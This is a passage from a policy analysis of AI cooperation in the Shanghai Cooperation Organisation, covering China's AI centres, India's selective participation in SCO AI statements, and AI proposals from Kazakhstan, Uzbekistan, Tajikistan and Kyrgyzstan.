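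### The BRICS centre and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's AI centre for BRICS is older and has a longer public record. Its operation base opened at a conference in Shanghai on 3 January 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils initiatives to bolster artificial intelligence* (2025). That July, the centre launched a committee of companies and released a guide for AI companies that want to expand abroad, which the organisers called its first key outcome. It also introduced an AI agent called Navigator to advise on foreign markets. A supporting database covers AI policies, trade zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025).

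Companies from any BRICS country could use these tools, and an official involved said they were meant for BRICS companies generally. But a guide to foreign markets is most useful to companies that already have something to export, and many of those are Chinese. If the SCO centre follows the same model, its first results may be contracts.

Unlike the cooperation centre, the World AI Cooperation Organization is an independent intergovernmental organisation. It is to promote cooperation on AI and its "beneficial, safe, and equitable" development, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) presented it as a response to calls from developing countries to narrow the digital divide. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding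 agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

Eight of the ten SCO members signed: Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The list in the SCO's *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Opens in Shanghai* (2026) does not include India or Iran. It also includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which are SCO partners but not members, so 11 of the 29 founders have some tie to the organisation.

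The new organisation could make the SCO less important in AI. The seven other SCO members that signed the agreement can now work on AI with China under it, without India's consent. At Bishkek, Uzbekistan called for closer links between the two organisations.

### Development help or a channel for Chinese technology

Supporters of China's programme point to unequal access to AI. China News Service cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 87% of AI models and 91% of venture capital funding, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data centre capacity. Igor Khodachek of the European University at St Petersburg told Xinhua that the United States grants access to its models through alliances, whereas China treats AI as an inclusive public good. He thought such cooperation could take shape in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation through education,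 specialist training and start-ups.

Some earlier projects support this view. According to Xinhua's June 2026 survey of digital work in the SCO, a 5G network built with Chinese companies helped raise internet use in Kyrgyzstan from 43% to more than 70%, and a joint platform has brought remote medical consultations to the whole of Tajikistan. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had good reason to pick successes, but better internet access and medical advice are real benefits, whatever China gains in return.

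The other reading is that China is building markets and influence. *Xi Jinping Uses SCO Stage to Push AI Cooperation, Challenge Western Dominance* (Ticong, 2025) describes the offer of a centre as part of a campaign against Western dominance. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw the World AI Cooperation Organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains that India has joined. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology".

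A training course can give an Uzbek engineer useful skills and also make Chinese tools the ones she knows best. China Daily's *SCO member states encouraged to collaborate in bridging digital divide* (2025) reports that, at the Tianjin forum, a Kyrgyz official said companies in his country were already building language models on Chinese open-source work, and the head of Tajikistan's AI council suggested using Tajik hydropower to train Chinese models. The Kyrgyz companies are gaining a skill, while Tajikistan would mainly be selling electricity unless it also got a share of the computing power.

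There is demand for Chinese help. At a forum in Nanjing in December 2026, an executive of Turkmenistan's state telecommunications company asked China to work with Central Asia on training, regional language models and infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). An SCO deputy secretary-general tried a Chinese translation device at the forum and said he planned to buy several.

The centre has published too little to settle the argument. The published summaries of its plan support both readings, while the record of the BRICS centre favours the one based on trade. It would help to know whether the centre also teaches people to use non-Chinese models, who owns the shared datasets, and whether mutual recognition ever leads China to accept a standard written in Uzbekistan or Kazakhstan.

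Open-source models reduce the risks of depending on China. Once a country has downloaded one, it can run the model on its own machines, keep its data within its borders and keep using the model if relations with China deteriorate. The country would still need chips, engineers and newer versions.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 mostly preserve this advantage. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and computing clusters, but exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to using them through websites or apps. An SCO country could therefore keep the open models it has, but would need Beijing's permission to run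 a restricted Chinese model on its own computers.

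## Where India and the Central Asian members stand

Each SCO government decides how much AI cooperation to accept from China. India did not join the Tianjin AI statement, though it joined most of the SCO's other digital texts. The four Central Asian members joined the statement, made their own proposals and kept looking for partners elsewhere.

### What India has signed

Narendra Modi signed the SCO's Tianjin Declaration, which covers cooperation on AI, but nine members issued a separate AI statement without India. News reports in September 2025 described only the declaration and gave the impression that India had joined all of the SCO's AI commitments. Republic World's *India Pledges Commitment to AI Collaboration At SCO Summit* (2025) reported that India had joined the other members in deepening cooperation on AI. Storyboard18 (2025) wrote that "member states, including India" had agreed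 to work together on the risks.

The nine are China and the eight countries that reaffirmed their support for China's Belt and Road programme in the declaration. Because the organisation has ten members, this match means only that India stayed out both times.

| SCO text | India's position |
|---|---|
| Information security agreement, 2009 | Not yet a member; later accession unconfirmed |
| Digital economy statements, 2020 and 2025 | Issued in the name of the leaders as a group |
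| AI programme, 2022 | Has a signature block for India |
| Digital transformation statement, 2023 | Issued at the end of India's year as chair |
| Astana Declaration, 2024 | Joined |
| Tianjin Declaration, 2025 | Signed |
| Tianjin AI statement, 2025 | Absent |
| Tianjin science and innovation statement, 2025 | Absent |
| Moscow communiqué, November 2025 | Joined |
| Data centre concept, April 2026 | Attendance at the meeting not published |
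| Bishkek Declaration, 2026 | Signed |
| Information security plan for 2026–2028 | Approved with the other leaders |
| AI memorandum, 2026 | Very probably signed |

It is unclear whether India ever joined the 2009 agreement. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Brief on India-SCO Cooperation*, dated July 2026, does not mention it. But India has accepted the agreement's vocabulary. At Tianjin it joined the other members in promising deeper cooperation on "international information security". At Bishkek, Modi was among the leaders who signed the summit documents, including the plan on that subject, according to The Hitavada's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration marking regional alliance's 25th anniversary summit* (2026).

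The evidence that India signed the AI memorandum is indirect. *SCO Summit Outcomes Vs Expectations* (Chopra, 2026), which draws on India's foreign ministry, lists the memorandum among the outcomes of the Bishkek summit. It describes the memorandum as a chance for India to share its digital and AI experience and to promote "responsible and inclusive use of AI". India is unlikely to have publicised a memorandum that it had refused to sign. The prime minister's office gave it less attention, highlighting instead English as an official language, a forum on civilisations, and meetings for young scientists and authors (PMINDIA, 2026).

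### Why India stayed out of the AI statement

India does not seem to have given a public reason, so any explanation is an inference. The official account, *Prime Minister participates in the 25th SCO Summit in Tianjin, China* (narendramodi.in, 2025), lists the summit's main subjects, from counter-terrorism to sustainable development, and AI is not among them.

In the Tianjin declaration, India accepted equal rights to AI, joint work on risks and two UN resolutions on the subject, so none of these can have kept it from joining the Tianjin statement on AI. The AI statement did more to promote other members' projects. In it, the nine other members welcomed two Chinese initiatives and a Russian conference by name, but no Indian project. The declaration was more balanced, placing China's idea of a "community of common destiny" next to India's slogan "One Earth. One Family. One Future".

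The clauses on infrastructure and on rules and standards may have been another obstacle. In the Russian text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the nine used the word *sopryazhenie*, roughly "linking up", in both clauses. In the declaration, the eight supporters of the Belt and Road used the same word for connecting it with the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc. An Indian diplomat could easily have read the AI statement as an extension of the Belt and Road.

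India objects to the Belt and Road largely because one of its main routes crosses a part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls and India claims. Modi repeated at Bishkek that connectivity projects should respect sovereignty and territorial integrity. A general promise to link projects might raise that problem, though a data centre in Tashkent would not.

Distrust of Chinese technology probably mattered too. In 2020, after a deadly clash on the border with China, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, citing its sovereignty and security. India therefore has its own reasons to support the SCO's clause on governing the national internet, and it can cite that clause to justify keeping its systems separate from China's.

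India was also missing from the science statement, which suggests that it objected to more than the wording on AI. The Tianjin Declaration records that statement as adopted, so the members did not leave out every text that India had declined.

India probably objected to particular terms or projects, since it did not reject all AI cooperation within the SCO. Two months later, it joined the Moscow communiqué, which referred favourably to the AI statement, and it apparently signed the 2026 memorandum.

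### What India promotes instead

India has been willing to cooperate on AI with countries outside the SCO. Just before the Tianjin summit, India and Japan launched an initiative on large language models, data centres and AI governance during Modi's visit to Tokyo, Republic World reported. India has since joined the American-led Pax Silica framework. In June 2026 it agreed with France to create a working group on AI governance, according to narendramodi.in.

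India also needs Chinese help less than the smaller members do. In 2024 its government approved 103 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, to which Modi personally invited Japan's prime minister. India wants to lead international discussions on AI, so it has little reason to support a statement built around another country's initiatives.

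India's main digital export is what it calls digital public infrastructure: shared public systems for services such as identity and payments. The best known is the Unified Payments Interface, which moves money between bank accounts in real time. India and France agreed to make it more widely usable in France. In May 2023, while India chaired the SCO, the members' digital ministers backed India's proposal to promote such infrastructure.

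AI and digital public infrastructure did not become lasting Indian themes in the SCO. The foreign ministry mentions neither in its 2026 brief, which counts more than 130 meetings and events during India's 2022–2023 chairmanship and lists five new areas of work: start-ups and innovation, traditional medicine, science and technology, youth, and shared Buddhist heritage.

In *SCO at 25*, Jacob (2026) argues that India could now press the SCO for interoperable digital systems, simpler customs and better access to Eurasian markets. Interoperable systems can exchange data or payments while each country keeps control of its own system, so they are easier to reconcile with digital sovereignty than a shared data centre. However, a country that builds its payment system on Indian technology may come to depend on Indian companies.

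India's AI work in the SCO is modest for now. In November 2026 it hosted the organisation's first Civilisational Dialogue Forum in New Delhi. The participants adopted a communiqué that includes using AI to digitise cultural heritage, according to Free Press Journal's *SCO Civilisational Dialogue Forum Concludes In Delhi With Indraprastha Communiqué* (2026). Digitising heritage raises few of the problems that come with common standards or linked infrastructure.

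### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has a ministry of artificial intelligence and wants to be a regional AI hub. In the Tianjin Declaration, SCO members noted a proposal to use Alem.AI, Kazakhstan's international AI centre in Astana, to help put innovations into practice.

At Bishkek, according to CADE, Kazakhstan proposed a regional network of AI centres involving universities, research institutions and technology companies. It also proposed a shared digital platform for tracking cargo. A network is easier to agree on than a joint centre because each institution can keep its own owner, budget and data. But it may achieve very little unless somebody funds joint research or gives the weaker institutions access to computers.

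Kazakh researchers are already working with their neighbours without waiting for the SCO. On 16 July 2026, ISSAI, an AI institute at Nazarbayev University in Astana, signed a memorandum with a research institute under Uzbekistan's digital ministry. They plan joint research, training and exchanges of knowledge (ISSAI, 2026). A regional network would do roughly the same things on a larger scale, but more parties would have to agree.

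### Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan has influenced the SCO's digital texts for longer. According to the President of Uzbekistan, SCO leaders approved the 2019 concept for cooperation on digitalisation at his country's suggestion. The 2020 statement on the digital economy was also an Uzbek initiative.

Uzbekistan's main AI proposal at Bishkek was an "Open Multilingual Data Corpus". *Address by the President of the Republic of Uzbekistan Shavkat Mirziyoyev* (2026) did not describe its contents, but the name suggests a shared collection of text, and perhaps speech, in the members' languages. It could give developers some of the Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Tajik material they lack.

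An open corpus could be more useful than one that a single country controls. If "open" means that anyone may download the data, a university in Samarkand could use the corpus on the same terms as a company in Shanghai, though the company would probably have more computing power and might benefit sooner. The members would also have to decide who selects the texts. If governments do, a model trained on the corpus may learn little about subjects those governments censor.

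Mirziyoyev also offered to host an SCO forum on AI in Tashkent in 2027. His most practical suggestion may have been his request that the prime ministers start choosing projects, including digital infrastructure, for the planned SCO Development Bank. The bank could let the SCO finance a data centre, but the leaders have not opened it yet.

He also called for a region where "investments, technologies and knowledge can be freely exchanged". That is hard to reconcile with the principle that each state governs its own segment of the internet, at least if knowledge includes information that the 2009 agreement treats as harmful.

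### Tajikistan

On 25 July 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Tajik-sponsored resolution on the role of AI in creating new opportunities for sustainable development in Central Asia. In it, the assembly noted an initiative to create a regional AI centre in Dushanbe.

Five weeks later, SCO leaders welcomed the resolution in the Tianjin Declaration, and the nine welcomed it again in their AI statement. This was a diplomatic success for Tajikistan, a small country, and India supported the resolution too, at least in the declaration. But the General Assembly had only noted the plan for a centre, and such resolutions do not oblige governments to fund anything, so Tajikistan still needs somebody to supply the computers and staff.

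At Bishkek, Tajikistan proposed a regional digital platform on agriculture and the environment. The platform could give the Dushanbe centre a practical use, although CADE's account does not link the two.

### Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan contributed mainly through its year as chair, when it hosted the April meeting that approved the data centre concept. The SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz minister, Azamat Zhamankulov, called for closer cooperation on digital infrastructure, uses of AI, cybersecurity and training. Delegates also visited an AI forum on "trust and sustainable development".

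Kyrgyzstan's year as chair ended with the Bishkek summit and the AI memorandum. A chair can put a subject on the agenda and keep negotiations moving, but it cannot make other members fund what they approve. Kyrgyzstan also appears to have made no large AI proposal at the summit, as CADE lists proposals only from China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

### Kazakhstan's partnership in Washington

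SCO membership has not kept Kazakhstan from working with the United States on AI. In 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed a joint statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington. The Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* describes a shared approach to AI that includes regulation favourable to innovation, support for start-ups, private investment and wider access to computing power. The partners particularly emphasise the physical basis of AI: critical minerals, energy, data centres, semiconductors, engineers and reliable supply chains.

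Much of this overlaps with what the SCO and China offer. Kazakhstan has also signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. In May 2026, in Astana, the leaders of the Eurasian Economic Union signed another statement on responsible AI, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Eurasian Intergovernmental Council Meeting Held in Cholpon-Ata*. Kazakhstan is therefore cooperating on AI with China, Russia and the United States.

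This is good evidence that the SCO does not demand exclusive loyalty, but it is a fairly easy test because the partnership also rests on a joint statement, and Kazakhstan can sign several such statements as long as none requires it to break another. The test would be harder if an American supplier offered advanced chips for a data centre that the SCO wanted to use for its regional network, on condition that Chinese companies had no access to the site.

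### Whether the SCO is a bloc

Umarov (2026) argues in *As It Turns 25, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization Reflects the New World* that the SCO's looseness makes it attractive to its smaller members. Umarov, who studies China and Central Asia at the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, thinks this looseness lets Central Asian governments take Chinese investment and Russian energy while moving closer to Washington and Brussels. He adds that the rivalries India and Pakistan brought into the SCO make it harder for any one country to use the organisation for its own ends.

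His main evidence is how the SCO responded to Russia's wars. Russia failed to win the organisation's support over Georgia's breakaway regions in 2008 and Crimea in 2014, and members still had not united behind it more than four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At Bishkek, Modi publicly urged Vladimir Putin to end the war.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) took a very different view after the Tianjin summit. Its *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc* (2025) argued that 50% American tariffs on India had pushed the main members together. It cited as evidence the thaw between India and China, the members' condemnation of Israeli and American strikes on Iran, and the planned Development Bank. PISM expected greater cohesion to strengthen pressure for changes to international institutions and to make Western pressure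 on individual members less effective.

The members deny being a bloc. In the Tianjin Declaration they rejected "bloc" approaches to international problems, and at Bishkek the secretary-general praised the organisation's "non-bloc character", according to SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026). These denials are weak evidence, since an anti-Western bloc would have good reason to deny being one. The members' joint commitments are better evidence.

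On AI, that record mostly supports Umarov's view. PISM wrote that the Tianjin summit had endorsed Chinese proposals for a development bank and for mechanisms on investment, export credit and AI. But in the organisation's declaration, only "interested" members decided to set up the bank, and the members merely noted the proposals on export credit, investment and AI. PISM also saw the summit as a moment of unity, but India did not join the AI statement made there.

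PISM was right that the members share complaints about Western power. All ten, including India, supported equal rights to AI and opposed unilateral coercive measures. They could vote together on such questions at the UN, but building something together is much harder than agreeing on what other countries should stop doing.

Umarov's argument also has a gap. A weak organisation does not necessarily leave its smaller members free, because they can become dependent on China through loans, equipment and software without signing any SCO commitment. The Central Asian governments are also asking for projects that need more commitment than the SCO has so far managed. A multilingual corpus needs a host and access rules, and a regional data centre needs an owner and a budget. If the members can't agree on these, the smaller ones will probably each negotiate with China alone.
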